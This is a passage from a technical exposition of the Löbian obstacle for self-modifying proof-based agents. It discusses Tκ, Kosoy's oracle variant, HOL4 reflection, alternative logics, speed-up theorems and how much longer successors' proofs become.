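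Soares and Vanessa Kosoy, who was adapting the design to a mathematical measure of intelligence, disagreed about whether the line of agents also loses strength over time. Kosoy objected that κ stands for an actual finite number, so by the agents' own theory the line of equally trusted successors ends after finitely many generations. Soares replied that no agent ever learns anything about κ, and that every agent can approve another of the same kind. Tκ does not rule out that κ is 0, in which case the successor's theory might be inconsistent. But the goal would then have no steps left to cover, so the parent's proof still works.

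Soares is right that the line of successors never gets stuck, but there is still a loss when the goal concerns a fixed date.

Suppose a condition must hold at step 100. The κ steps that begin with step t include step 100 only if κ > 100 − t, so an agent acting at step t may assume this inequality when it proves the condition. At step 0 the agent may assume κ > 100, which gives it the strength of PA+101. Its successor has the same axioms but must prove the same condition assuming only κ > 99, which gives it the strength of PA+100. By step 100 the available strength has fallen to PA+1.

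If the condition is a Δ0 statement, every theory on the ladder can prove it when it is true, so the only loss is longer proofs. For example, suppose a machine checks at step 100 all proofs in PA+50 of up to N symbols, and opens a valve if one of them ends in a contradiction. "The valve stays shut" is then the bounded consistency statement Con_T(N), where T is PA+50. Up to step 50, an agent has at least PA+51, which proves Con(PA+50), and the statement about the valve follows in a few lines. The agent at step 51 has only PA+50, so it has to prove the statement without Con(PA+50), and the length of such proofs grows much faster with N than the length of proofs that use Con(PA+50).

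Goals that always cover the same number of steps ahead avoid this loss. An agent concerned only with the next ten steps has PA+1 for the first and PA+10 for the tenth, and so does every later agent. A designer who chooses Tκ should therefore state goals relative to the present step where possible, because successors reason in weaker and weaker theories about any condition tied to a fixed date.

### Kosoy's oracle

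Kosoy proposed a variant in which the goal G does not need a time limit. Each agent can consult an oracle, a black box that answers questions of the form "is κ greater than n?". The oracle always answers yes, although the agents' theory cannot prove that it will. The agent does b if the oracle has answered yes for some n and Tκ proves "if κ > n and the agent does b, then G".

The schema still lowers κ by one when the parent uses the successor's theorem, so Kosoy has the successor prove its statements with κ+1 in place of κ. After receiving the answer "κ > n", the successor needs a proof of "if κ+1 > n and the successor does b, then G", where κ+1 also replaces κ inside G. (κ can occur in G because the oracle's answers affect what the agents do.) The schema turns this into "if κ > n and the successor does b, then G". The successor's source code lets it act only when the oracle has confirmed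 κ > n, so the parent can conclude G. The parent needs to assume only κ > 0, which its own oracle confirms.

Kosoy claimed that this variant loses no proof strength, and comparing it with the ladder supports the claim. An agent in any generation may assume κ > n for any n it chooses, so it can use every finite level of the ladder, and its strength does not decline towards a fixed end date.

The drawback is that procrastination becomes possible again, as Kosoy accepted. The variant gives a real guarantee only for goals whose failure becomes certain after finitely many steps. Suppose such a goal fails, and the failure is certain by step N. The agents have asked the oracle only finitely many questions by then, so some finite value of κ is large enough to make all its answers correct. With that value, the agents would have acted in exactly the same way and the goal would still have failed. But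 the first agent's proof holds for every value of κ, so this is impossible. The argument does not cover the goal "somebody presses the button at some time", because its failure never becomes certain.

Soares suspected that the oracle was Herreshoff's soundness chain in another form, with the answers "κ > n" corresponding to the conditions ψ(n). Kosoy agreed that the variant is closer to that chain than to Fallenstein's design, but noted its advantage of not depending on an arbitrary choice of unprovable sentence. A parent can approve new software on the same hardware, but it can test a newly built oracle on only finitely many questions. Kosoy considered the case of a new oracle only partly solved.

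A further version, in which Kosoy let κ stand for an ordinal, was meant to let the agents prove that their line is infinite by verifying κ ≥ ω. Soares objected that ordinals have no infinite descending sequence, and Kosoy answered that the shift by one meant that nothing had to descend. The proof instead failed because the schema replaces κ with κ−1, but some ordinals, including ω, have no predecessor, and the agent cannot tell whether κ is one of them. Kosoy found the error and withdrew the ordinal version, but the error does not affect the version with whole numbers.

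### A version inside a proof assistant

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar built a relative of Tκ in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). Their example is an operating system that can install new versions of itself but must never overwrite a certain file.

The problem is easy if every version keeps the same installer and proof checker. The installer requires a proof that the new version behaves safely until the next replacement, and it compares the code to confirm that the replacement mechanism is unchanged. The designer has to establish only once that the checker is correct and that what it accepts is true. This design is enough if the designer accepts never improving the checker.

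Versions that may change the mechanism need a principle that works repeatedly. In place of κ, Fallenstein and Kumar use strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that neither taking power sets nor uniting fewer, smaller sets can reach them from below. HOL cannot prove that any exist, but if one does, it provides a model of HOL, and whatever HOL proves is true in that model. Let Large(t) say that there are t of these cardinals, one inside another. Let Safe(t, v) say that version v, with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. The installer accepts v only with a proof of this statement:

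> For every t, if Large(t), then Safe(t, v).

HOL4 then proves that for every version v with such a proof, and for every t, Large(t+1) implies Safe(t, v). The index in the assumption is now one higher than the number of updates for which v is shown to be safe. But the original system is safe for t+1 updates if every version it could accept is safe for t updates, so Large(t+1) implies that the original system is safe for t+1 updates. The original system therefore satisfies the same condition that it imposes on its updates, and each update can satisfy it too.

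The case t = 0 covers each version's own behaviour before the next replacement, and Large(0) provides no inaccessible cardinals. So every version must prove its ordinary safety in plain HOL, with the same resources as the version before it. The cardinals are used only to establish trust in later versions. At the top level, the designer must assume Large(t) for every t, which is an infinite hierarchy. This assumption is much stronger than anything in Tκ, but it has a model if set theory is consistent with a Mahlo cardinal, a larger kind of cardinal that set theorists often assume. Fallenstein and Kumar automated the proofs of their reflection principles and left building an actual self-modifying system for later work.

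### Changing the logic, or giving up proofs

Weaver responds to the Löbian obstacle by changing what entitles an agent to act. His systems add to PA a predicate, "assertible", for sentences that a rational agent is entitled to assert. If such a system proves only true sentences of arithmetic, it in effect verifies its own soundness, and every generation can use the same system. In return, Weaver gives up the general principle that whatever is assertible holds, and he gives up classical logic for statements about assertibility. A sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible" shows why. Anything the agent establishes becomes assertible, so assuming L leads to a contradiction, and the system proves that L is false. In classical logic, it would follow that L is assertible. Since the negation of L is also assertible, a contradiction would then be assertible. Weaver's logic prevents this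 by not allowing the step from "it is false that L is not assertible" to "L is assertible". In Kosoy's view, Weaver's agents still share a defect with those that use Tκ, because by their own theory the line of successors is effectively finite.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, changes the rules of belief rather than the standard for acting. The standard logic of belief includes positive introspection: if an agent believes φ, it believes that it believes φ. This corresponds to the third of the provability facts behind Löb's theorem, that T proves □σ → □□σ. Ahrenbach shows that an agent that follows this rule, is required to have consistent beliefs, and can form self-referential sentences ends up believing a contradiction. His two logics drop the rule. One instead requires that the agent believe φ only if its beliefs leave open that it knows φ, and the other imposes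 a weaker condition of the same kind.

A proof-based agent cannot drop positive introspection, because any theory that contains PA has it. The logics also describe only an agent's view of its own knowledge and belief, and Ahrenbach proves nothing about successors.

The rules for knowledge have a more serious flaw, because they fail for the self-referential agents that Ahrenbach wants to model. He keeps the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and the rule that the agent knows every theorem of the logic. Let L be the sentence "the agent does not know L". If the agent knew L, L would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the logic proves that the agent does not know L. But that is L, so L is a theorem and the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. This argument, known as the knower paradox, does not use positive introspection, so dropping that axiom does not help. The argument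 does not apply to the rules for belief, because beliefs may be false.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport drop the requirement of proof. A parent that maximises expected utility approves a successor if, by its own probabilities, it expects building that successor to do at least as well as the alternatives. It does not have to show that each of the successor's conclusions is true. Such a parent can be wrong about its successor, so the line of successors loses the protection that proofs give against accumulating errors. Designers also have no proof lengths to compare, and the difficulty is instead in estimating the probabilities well.

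A designer can also combine the two approaches. Fallenstein and Soares consider formal logic well suited to reasoning about source code but poorly suited to reasoning about the physical world. In their model, an expected utility function captures the agent's uncertainty about the world, and the agent proves statements about that function. Löb's theorem still applies to those proofs, so the agent needs Tκ or one of the descending chains.

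## Measuring how much longer proofs get one step down

Each link of the consistency chain joins a parent that reasons in Tₙ to a successor that reasons in Tₙ₊₁. The parent's extra axiom is "if ψ(n), then Con(Tₙ₊₁)", and the successor's is the same with n+1 in place of n. How much a proof grows depends on whether it moves up to the parent or down to the successor.

### Copying a proof upward

The parent can prove the successor's extra axiom, which is a Π1 statement, so it can reproduce any proof the successor finds by first proving the axiom and then copying the successor's proof line by line. A successor's proof of ℓ symbols becomes a parent's proof of ℓ + c symbols, where c is the same for every theorem.

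The number c stays small. The argument from Con(Tₙ₊₁) to the successor's axiom is the same at every level, so a single PA proof covers all n, and the particular n can then be substituted. The rest of the proof checks ψ(n), and its length is polynomial in the number of binary digits of n. Even for the millionth generation, n has only twenty binary digits. An agent m generations back can also copy the proof by proving the extra axioms in between one after another, with a total added length roughly proportional to m.

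It also follows that the successor gives up exactly one sentence, Con(Tₙ₊₁). Adding it to Tₙ₊₁ immediately yields the parent's axiom, "if ψ(n), then Con(Tₙ₊₁)", because a conditional follows from its second half. So Tₙ and Tₙ₊₁ + Con(Tₙ₊₁) have the same theorems, and the lengths of their proofs differ by at most a fixed amount.

### No computable limit on the loss

Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, says Gödel was the first to study the lengths of proofs, in a short 1936 paper. Gödel measured length in steps rather than symbols. He compared arithmetic about numbers with arithmetic that also covers sets of numbers, then sets of such sets, and so on, and he claimed that moving up each level shortens some proofs by more than any computable function. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof of that claim.

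Each link of the chain adds one axiom and no new kind of object. *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms* (Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, 1971) proves the speed-up theorem that fits this case, and Saitou and Noguchi verified the theorem in Lean. If T does not prove σ, no computable function f of the length of a theorem's proof in T + σ bounds the length of its shortest proof in T for every theorem of T.

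Pudlák (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, gives a proof of a few lines:

1. Suppose there is such an f. We may assume that f never decreases.
2. Take any sentence β. The theory T + "not σ" proves β exactly when T proves "σ or β".
3. T + σ proves "σ or β" trivially, by writing down the axiom σ and attaching "or β". The length of this proof depends only on the lengths of σ and β, so we can compute it.
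4. By line 1, if T proves "σ or β" at all, it does so within a number of symbols that we can also compute. We can list every string up to that length and see whether one of them is a proof. This tells us whether T + "not σ" proves β.
5. T + "not σ" is consistent, because T does not prove σ, and it contains PA. No algorithm can decide what such a theory proves. So f does not exist.

Let T be the successor's theory Tₙ₊₁ and let σ be Con(Tₙ₊₁). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove σ. T + σ is the parent's theory, up to the fixed amount. So no computable function of the length of the parent's proof bounds the length of the successor's shortest proof of the same theorem.

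A much weaker theory would not help a designer. *Speedup for Presburger Arithmetic* (Daoud and Pakhomov, 2025) states the theorem for every theory that contains Robinson arithmetic, which is roughly PA without induction. The theorem does not apply to Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, because an algorithm can decide all its sentences, so line 5 fails. But it cannot express statements about programs and proofs, so a tiling agent could not use it to reason about a successor.

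### The sentences that show the loss

The proof above shows that bad theorems exist without producing one. Self-reference produces one directly. Fix a computable function f that never decreases, and a number k. Write T for Tₙ₊₁, and let β be a sentence equivalent to this:

> The program for f halts on input k, and no proof in T of "Con(T) or β" has f(k) symbols or fewer.

Suppose T had such a short proof of "Con(T) or β". Then the program's run, written out as a proof in T, would refute β. Together with "Con(T) or β", this would give a proof of Con(T), which Gödel's theorem rules out. So no short proof exists, and β is true. The program's check of every string of at most f(k) symbols can also be written out in T. This proves β, and "Con(T) or β" follows. The successor therefore proves the disjunction, but only with more than f(k) symbols.

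The parent proves Con(T) and then attaches "or β". Its proof consists of a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of digits of k, so it has fewer than k symbols once k is large enough. If the fixed part takes 50,000 symbols, k = 100,000 is large enough. With f(k) = 2ᵏ, the successor then needs more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ symbols to prove a theorem the parent proves in fewer than 100,000. Because the parent never examines β, f can be any computable function, even one the parent cannot prove halts on every input.

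These sentences are very artificial. β is a statement about proofs of a sentence that contains β, and the parent learns nothing from the disjunction that it had not already learned from Con(T). A designer would have no reason to give an agent a goal of this form. The theorem still limits what a designer can promise, because for every computable f, the guarantee "the successor's proofs are at most f times as long" is false for some theorem.

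When we count lines instead of symbols, as Gödel did, there is no limit on how much longer the successor's proofs can be. Pudlák reports a theorem of Richard Statman, which Buss improved, that covers theories with finitely many axiom schemas, such as those on the chain. For some fixed number k, the parent proves infinitely many sentences in k lines each, but no fixed number of lines per proof is enough for the successor to prove them all.

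### Bounded consistency, where both lengths can be estimated

Pudlák remarks that almost no concrete sentences have a proven non-trivial lower bound on proof length. The exception is bounded consistency, Con_T(N), where T is again the successor's theory Tₙ₊₁.

The parent proves Con(T) and substitutes the particular N. The length of its proof grows only with log N, and the number of lines is the same for every N.

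The successor has no proof of Con(T) to start from. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák showed that its proofs of Con_T(N) need at least N^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0. The argument is Gödel's own with lengths attached:

1. Self-reference gives a sentence δ(N) equivalent to "no proof of δ(N) in T has N symbols or fewer".
2. Suppose there were such a short proof. A program can check a proof in a time polynomial in its length, and T can reproduce the check in a proof of polynomial length, say N² symbols. This refutes δ(N), so T would contain a contradiction of about N² symbols.
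3. T is consistent, so every proof of δ(N) has more than N symbols.
4. T can carry out line 2 for all numbers in one general proof, which shows that Con_T(N²) implies δ(N). Inserting a particular N costs only a power of log N.
5. A proof of Con_T(N²) therefore yields a proof of δ(N) that is hardly longer. By line 3, the proof of Con_T(N²) must have about N symbols or more.

The square in line 2 makes the bound for Con_T(N) the square root of N, so ε is 1/2. If the check in line 2 took N⁴ symbols, ε would be 1/4, the exponent in Friedman's original bound. So the exponent depends only on how many symbols T needs to confirm that a given proof exists.

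Pudlák sharpened this in 1987. Krajíček and Pudlák report in *On the Structure of Initial Segments of Models of Arithmetic* (1989) that if confirming a proof of N symbols takes f(N) symbols, the lower bound is proportional to the inverse of f. They used this result to get a single exponent for infinitely many fragments of PA at once. The same analysis should give one exponent for the whole consistency chain, since its theories differ only in the number that the extra axiom mentions. Pudlák's best bound is N/(log N)², which is nearly proportional to N. It holds for a proof system with Rosser's C-rule, which lets a proof name an object once it has shown that one exists.

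### Why a polynomial is enough

Pudlák found a proof of polynomial length that the successor can use instead of listing every string of up to N symbols. It relies on a definition of truth for formulas up to a given depth of nesting, which a theory can give even though it cannot define truth for all of its own formulas. This is enough because a proof of N symbols contains no formula nested more than N deep.

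1. T defines "true" for formulas of depth at most N. The definition builds each depth from the one below, and its length is polynomial in N.
2. T proves that every axiom up to this depth is true in this sense, and that the rules of proof lead from true formulas to true formulas.
3. T concludes, step by step, that every line of every proof with at most N symbols is true.
4. "0 = 1" is not true, so no such proof ends in it.

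Pudlák proved this for theories that have finitely many axioms and can code finite sequences, and extended it to theories with certain axiom schemas, including PA and ZF. The successor's theory is PA with one more axiom. T can show that this axiom is true by using it, so the proof still works.

For finitely axiomatized theories with the C-rule, the 1987 paper lowers the upper bound to a constant multiple of N. A proof of contradiction with N symbols can be rewritten so that its formulas nest only about √N deep. A truth definition for depth d takes about d² symbols, so one for depth √N takes about N. This leaves only a small gap above the lower bound of N/(log N)².

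A designer should be careful about giving the successor infinitely many separate axioms. Pudlák, following a suggestion by Pakhomov, takes two theories, S and U, and adds to S, for each number, an axiom saying that the number does not encode a proof of a contradiction in U. If S has no polynomially long proofs of Con_U(N), as Pudlák conjectures for a suitable U, then the enlarged theory has no polynomially long proofs of its own bounded consistency. The length of the successor's proofs of Con_{Tₙ}(N), the bounded consistency of its parent's theory, is a separate question, which Freund (2018) called "wide open" in *Polynomial Consistency Proofs*.

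### What the bounds mean for particular N

The theorems don't specify the constants, so those below are illustrative. The parent's proof takes 10,000 symbols plus 10 for each binary digit of N. The two lower bounds for the successor have a constant factor of 1, and its upper bound is N². The last column gives the number of N-symbol strings over a twenty-symbol alphabet, which the successor would have to list if it had no better method.

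| N | Parent | Successor, at least N^(1/4) | Successor, at least N/(log₂ N)² | Successor, at most N² | Strings to list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10,200 | 32 | 2,500 | 10¹² | 10^(1.3 million) |
| 10¹² | 10,400 | 1,000 | 6.3 × 10⁸ | 10²⁴ | 10^(1.3 trillion) |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 13,300 | 10²⁵ | 9 × 10⁹⁴ | 10²⁰⁰ | 10^(1.3 × 10¹⁰⁰) |

At N = 10⁶, both lower bounds are below the fixed part of the parent's proof length, so the theorems do not establish that the successor needs a longer proof. With these constants, the stronger bound exceeds the parent's proof length from about N = 5 million, and the weaker, fourth-root bound from about N = 10¹⁶. At N = 10¹², the stronger bound is about 630 million symbols, and an ordinary computer can store and check a proof of that length. At N = 10¹⁰⁰, the parent's proof still fits on a few pages, but even the weaker bound is 10²⁵ symbols, or ten trillion terabytes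 at one byte per symbol.

These lower bounds on the successor's proof length are polynomial in N but exponential in the length of the parent's proof, which grows with log N. With the constants in the table, ten extra symbols in the parent's proof double N, and each doubling multiplies the stronger bound by nearly 2 and the fourth-root bound by about 1.19.

The gap widens when a short expression names a much larger N. Let f(k) be a stack of k twos, so that f(4) = 65,536 and f(5) = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, and let the statement to be proved be "T has no proof of a contradiction with f(k) or fewer symbols". Pudlák shows that the length of the parent's proof grows only with log k, while the successor's proof needs at least a fixed power of f(k) symbols. If the exponent is 1/4, the successor needs at least 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ symbols at k = 5. The same holds for every computable function f that T can prove has a value for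 every input.

### Goodstein sequences

These examples are all about proofs, but most mathematics is not. In 1944, Reuben Goodstein proved a theorem about sequences of whole numbers. Each sequence starts with a number written in base 2, with its exponents also in base 2, so 4 is 2². Replacing every 2 with 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3³ − 1 = 26. In base 3, 26 is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, and replacing every 3 with 4 and subtracting 1 gives 41. The next terms are 60 and 83. Goodstein proved that every such sequence eventually reaches 0, whatever the starting number. The sequence that starts at 4 takes more than 10^(121 million) steps to do so.

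The sequence ends because replacing the base with the infinite ordinal ω at every stage gives a decreasing sequence of ordinals, and no such sequence can go on forever. The terms 4, 26, 41 and 60 become ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 and ω²·2 + ω·2. Changing the base leaves the ordinal the same, and subtracting 1 lowers it.

Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, although it proves the result for each individual starting number. The theorem is equivalent to the statement that F_ε₀, the function at level ε₀ of the fast-growing hierarchy, returns a value for every input. F_ε₀(1) is already larger than a stack of a billion exponentials.

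An agent at PA+1 on the finite ladder proves the general statement about F_ε₀ in one use of the soundness schema:

1. For each x, PA proves "F_ε₀(x) has a value".
2. A weak fragment of PA proves line 1 as a general statement about all x.
3. The soundness schema of PA, with "F_ε₀(x) has a value" for φ(x), gives "for every x, F_ε₀(x) has a value".

From there, any single case costs the agent only the digits of x, while its successor at PA needs a separate proof for each.

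This loss does not occur on the consistency chain, because the parents there could never prove the general statement. "F_ε₀(x) has a value" is a Σ1 statement, and Con(Tₙ₊₁) lets an agent infer truth from provability in Tₙ₊₁ only for Π1 statements. Freund and Pakhomov note that adding Π1 axioms to a theory does not let it prove that any more functions have a value for every input. Parent and successor both prove individual cases, and the same PA proofs are available to each. On the soundness chain, every agent can prove the general statement.

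### How PA proves a single case

A proof that computes F_ε₀(x) has to write the value down, which is already impossible at x = 1. Freund and Pakhomov construct polynomially long proofs that avoid writing it down by using Gerhard Gentzen's method from the 1930s.

F_ε₀(x) is the function at level ω_{x+1} applied to x, where ω₁ is ω, ω₂ is ω^ω, and each further step adds another ω to the tower. If every function below a given level always returns a value, so does the function at that level. PA therefore needs induction along the ordinals up to ω_{x+1}. Let R(γ) be the statement we want to prove by induction, here "the function at level γ always returns a value".

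1. Let J(γ) be the statement "for every β, if R holds everywhere below β, then R holds everywhere below β + ω^γ".
2. If R passes from all smaller ordinals to the next one, so does J.
3. Induction for J up to α therefore gives J(α). Taking β = 0, R holds everywhere below ω^α.

Each round turns induction up to α for a more complicated statement into induction up to ω^α for a simpler one. Induction up to 1 is trivial, so x + 1 rounds starting from there give induction up to ω_{x+1}.

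J contains R twice, so each round doubles the number of copies, and twenty rounds would produce a statement with about a million copies of R. Freund and Pakhomov replace J with an equivalent statement that contains R only once, in a single clause that covers both ordinals. The statement then grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, and the whole proof is polynomial in x.

The rounds need induction for more and more complicated statements as x grows, so no finite part of PA's axioms is enough for all of these short proofs. *Non-Compact Proofs* (Artemov, 2025) calls such reasoning non-compact, and its example is PA's proofs that its own finite fragments are consistent. If an agent can use induction only for statements with at most x alternating blocks of "for all" and "for some", every proof it has that F_ε₀(x) has a value is extremely long. The length grows too fast with x for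 primitive recursion, the ordinary kind of step-by-step definition, which rules out any practical proof in that fragment.

### Budgets for the successor

A designer can use a polynomial bound to work out how large a budget the successor needs, because the bound depends on a number in the sentence to be proved, which is N for Con_T(N) and x for F_ε₀(x). The successor does not have to search for the proof, since the truth definitions and Gentzen's rounds give a procedure for writing it down. If the required budget is too large, as it is for N = 10¹⁰⁰, the designer can find this out before building anything. For F_ε₀, the longer proofs hardly matter in practice, because a polynomial in x is small at x = 10, and F_ε₀(10) is already far larger than any number an agent could use.

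Suppose a parent has a proof of 10,400 symbols and builds a successor to prove the same theorem from weaker axioms. Some finite budget is enough for that theorem. But by the speed-up theorem, any rule that computes the budget from the length of the parent's proof will set it too low for some theorem.

Some sentences fall between these cases, with a loss that is computable but eventually exceeds every function that PA can prove to have a value for every input. One example is "no contradiction in T has F_ε₀(k) symbols or fewer". A parent on the consistency chain can prove it in a length polynomial in k, by combining Con(T) with PA's short proof that F_ε₀(k) has a value. The successor needs at least a fixed power of F_ε₀(k) symbols, by the lower bound for Con_T(N).

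## Judging whether the agent's own tasks are affected

The speed-up theorem affects an agent only if the agent needs theorems whose proofs become much longer in the weaker theory. A designer therefore has to examine the sentences the agent will actually try to prove.

Each agent on the consistency chain has to approve its successor by proving a sentence that has the same form in every generation. Its other proofs concern its tasks, for example "if the agent closes the valve, the tank stays sealed for a year". Some task sentences are theorems of PA, and every generation can use the same PA proof of such a sentence, so none ever needs a longer one. Other task sentences need the axioms that the chain adds to PA, and a later generation may be unable to prove them at all.

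### Approving the next generation

The parent at generation n has to prove that building a successor with theory Tₙ₊₁ leads to G or ∅. Most of the proof is the same for every n:

1. PA proves, in one general proof, "for every n, if Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, then building generation n+1 leads to G or ∅".
2. The parent substitutes its own n.
3. It proves ψ(n) by checking that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC.
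4. Its added axiom, "if ψ(n), then Con(Tₙ₊₁)", gives the consistency of Tₙ₊₁, and the approval follows.

Only the steps after the first depend on n, and their length is polynomial in the number of binary digits of n. *Truth and Feasible Reducibility* (2019) gives a polynomial-time procedure that turns any true statement of the form "m is a proof of k" into a formal proof of it in a weak fragment of PA. The same method works for a checker's rejection of m, which is what ψ(n) requires. At generation one million, n can encode only about four symbols from a twenty-symbol alphabet, too few for a proof of a contradiction, so the check ends almost at once.

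Generations may pass quickly. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, points out that an agent on such a chain has to rewrite itself every time it examines its own code, because it can trust only a weaker version. An agent that rewrote itself a thousand times a second for a century would reach generation 3 × 10¹², which has 42 binary digits. If checking ψ(n) takes 10d² symbols, where d is the number of binary digits in n, the check grows from 4,000 symbols at generation one million to about 17,600 at generation 3 × 10¹².

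The approval also shows how speed-up can help the agent. If the goal has a deadline and the environment is computable, the approval is a Δ0 statement, which PA proves without any added axiom by simulating the successor and its surroundings up to the deadline. But that proof repeats all of the successor's thinking, which the Vingean principle rules out. The added axiom replaces the simulation with a short general argument, and every generation has such an axiom for its own successor.

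Approving a successor with redesigned code takes a longer proof. If it has a new proof checker, the parent must also prove that this checker accepts only valid proofs in Tₙ₊₁. This is an ordinary statement about a program, and the designer should treat it as one of the agent's tasks.

### Tasks that PA can settle

If a goal has a deadline and the environment is computable, PA proves every true task sentence, just as it proves the approval. Discounted utilities and prohibitions with no end date lead to Π1 sentences, and PA proves only some of the true ones.

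For a task sentence that PA proves, let L be the length of its shortest proof in PA, and Lₙ the length of its shortest proof in Tₙ. Three facts follow from the definition of the chain.

1. Tₙ contains PA, so every PA proof is also a proof in Tₙ. Hence Lₙ is at most L.
2. The parent can copy the successor's proof after deriving the successor's axiom, which takes some small number cₙ of symbols. Hence Lₙ₊₁ is at least Lₙ − cₙ.
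3. A proof that uses the added axiom of Tₙ has to contain that axiom, with all the digits of n. Once n has more than L binary digits, any such proof is longer than L symbols. The shortest proof then does without the axiom, and Lₙ equals L.

Apart from a small overhead for copying, the shortest proof of this sentence can therefore only get longer down the chain. It never gets longer than L, so it grows by at most L − L₀ in total, even over infinitely many generations. It reaches L by generation 2ᴸ at the latest, which is about generation 10³⁰¹ for a PA proof of 1,000 symbols.

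The speed-up theorem also applies to T₀ and PA, so the designer cannot compute L from L₀. But the length of any PA proof of the sentence, even if it isn't the shortest, is a large enough budget for every generation. For example, if someone finds a PA proof of a billion symbols, no successor will need more than a billion symbols to prove the sentence.

The designer can often tell from the parent's proof that there is no loss. If the proof does not use the added axiom, it is already a PA proof, and every later agent can use it unchanged. For example, a proof that a sorting program sorts its input would normally use induction on the length of the list and not need a consistency axiom.

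The finite ladder over PA has the same upper limit, but its last agent is certain to reach it because that agent works in PA itself, which no agent on the consistency chain does. For example, let Con_PA(N) be the statement that no PA proof of up to N symbols ends in a contradiction. On the consistency chain, every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, and Tₙ₊₁ contains PA, so every generation proves Con(PA) and has a short proof of Con_PA(N). On the ladder, the agent at PA+1 has this short proof, but its successor, which works in PA, does not.

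The consistency chain does lengthen proofs of sentences about its own theories. For example, generation 9 has a short proof of Con_T(N) when T is T₁₀, but generation 10 needs a proof whose length is at least a fixed power of N. The only general method available to later generations is to list every string of up to N symbols, so the best known upper bound on their proof length is exponential in N.

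### Tasks that need more than PA

PA cannot prove Con(PA), but every generation can. Since every Tₙ₊₁ proves Con(PA), and Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, Tₙ also proves that PA + Con(PA) is consistent. Repeating this step proves the consistency of that theory with its own consistency statement added, and so on for any finite number of steps. Every generation can therefore prove any of these statements that a task depends on.

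The agents lose statements tied to a particular level of the chain. Generations 0 to 9 can prove Con(T₁₀), but later generations cannot. Such statements can arise from ordinary software. *A non-expert view on Turing machines, Proof Verifiers, and Mental reasoning* (2010) starts from a verifier that accepts a program when it has a proof that the program always halts. A new verifier with the added axiom that every program the old one accepts always halts will accept strictly more programs.

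The consistency chain does not support Π2 statements such as termination, but a similar construction works for a prohibition. Suppose a machine runs any program submitted with a proof in T₁₀ that the program never overwrites a certain file. The safety sentence is "this machine never overwrites the file, whatever anyone submits".

- If T₁₀ were inconsistent, it would prove every program harmless, including one that overwrites the file at once. So the safety sentence implies Con(T₁₀).
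- If T₁₀ is consistent, the Π1 statements it proves are true, and "this program never overwrites the file" is one of them. So Con(T₁₀) implies the safety sentence.

Generations 0 to 9 can prove that the machine is safe, but later generations cannot. The loss affects machines that stay in use after the generation that built them is replaced. A designer can avoid it by having the machine accept only proofs in PA, because the machine's safety then follows from Con(PA). Alternatively, each generation can replace the machine's checker with one for the theory below its own.

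*AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) proves that another kind of knowledge must run out after finitely many generations. The proof uses programs that print programs, which print further programs, and so on, such that every chain ends. Each such program stands for an ordinal, and an agent's level is the smallest ordinal above all those whose programs it knows to be of this kind. A parent that knows its child's code, and knows that the child is truthful, can write a program that prints every program the child would ever say is of this kind. The parent then knows that its own program is also of this kind. That program's ordinal equals the child's level, so the parent's level is higher. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so a line of single parents that know this about their children must end.

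This result does not apply to the consistency chain, because its agents trust one another only for Π1 statements of arithmetic, and "every line of descent ends" is a much stronger type of statement. Alexander notes that the child may still be faster than the parent and do better in practice. The falling ordinal may never matter for an agent that looks after a water tank.

### Searching for proofs and checking them

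The length of the shortest proof does not measure the effort of finding it. If an agent tries every string over a twenty-symbol alphabet in order of length, each ten symbols added to the proof multiply its work by about 10¹³. At a trillion strings a second, it would take half a second to try all strings of nine symbols and about 166,000 years to try all those of nineteen. Even the copying cost cₙ, which adds a negligible amount to the proof's length, would make this kind of search infeasible. But a parent that searches blindly could not find a proof of 5,000 symbols either, so no useful agent in any generation can work this way.

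In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an untrusted suggester supplies the proofs and a small trusted checker verifies them, so the model avoids blind search. This arrangement is common in software verification, where Amin traces it to LCF, a theorem prover from the 1970s. In Amin's scheme, a human, a search procedure or a large language model can propose the proofs. A bad suggester wastes time but cannot get a false statement past a correct checker.

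Because of this division, the suggester is also not confined to the successor's theory. It can conclude that a sentence is true by reasoning in the parent's theory or in ZFC, or by informed guessing, and then look for a proof that the weaker theory permits. The weakening limits only the final proof that the checker accepts, so it need not make the suggester less capable.

The agent still has to produce and read that proof. At a million symbols a second, a checker reads 630 million symbols in about ten minutes, 10¹² symbols in under twelve days, and 10²⁵ symbols in 300 billion years. Reading time is proportional to length, so a successor whose proofs are a hundred times longer takes a hundred times as long to check them, whereas blind search would become impossible.

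A simple checker also makes proofs longer. *MirrorShard* (2013), on a tool for program verification, notes that a checker with few rules is easier to trust but that small proof languages tend to produce large proofs. This extra length is present from the first agent on, and weakening the theories adds to it.

### Failure by inaction

A successor that cannot find short enough proofs falls back on ∅. It does not accept false statements, because its theory is sound. Amin's self-modifying interpreter is working code that behaves the same way. It accepted a change that lets a number act as a multiplication, so that (2 3 4) returns 24. It refused a change that would double every numerical result, because no proof exists that such a change leaves existing programs unaffected. The interpreter refuses the change before it can take effect and carries on as before.

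The parent's approval covers both G and ∅, so it is equally valid for a successor that does its job and for one that runs out of time on every proof search. The approval is therefore not evidence that the successor will be useful, and designers should test separately whether the successor finds proofs for typical tasks within its budget.

How much an agent loses by doing nothing depends on its goal. An agent that does nothing normally complies with a prohibition such as "do not overwrite the file". But if the goal is "someone seals the leak within a year", doing nothing leaves the leak open past the deadline.

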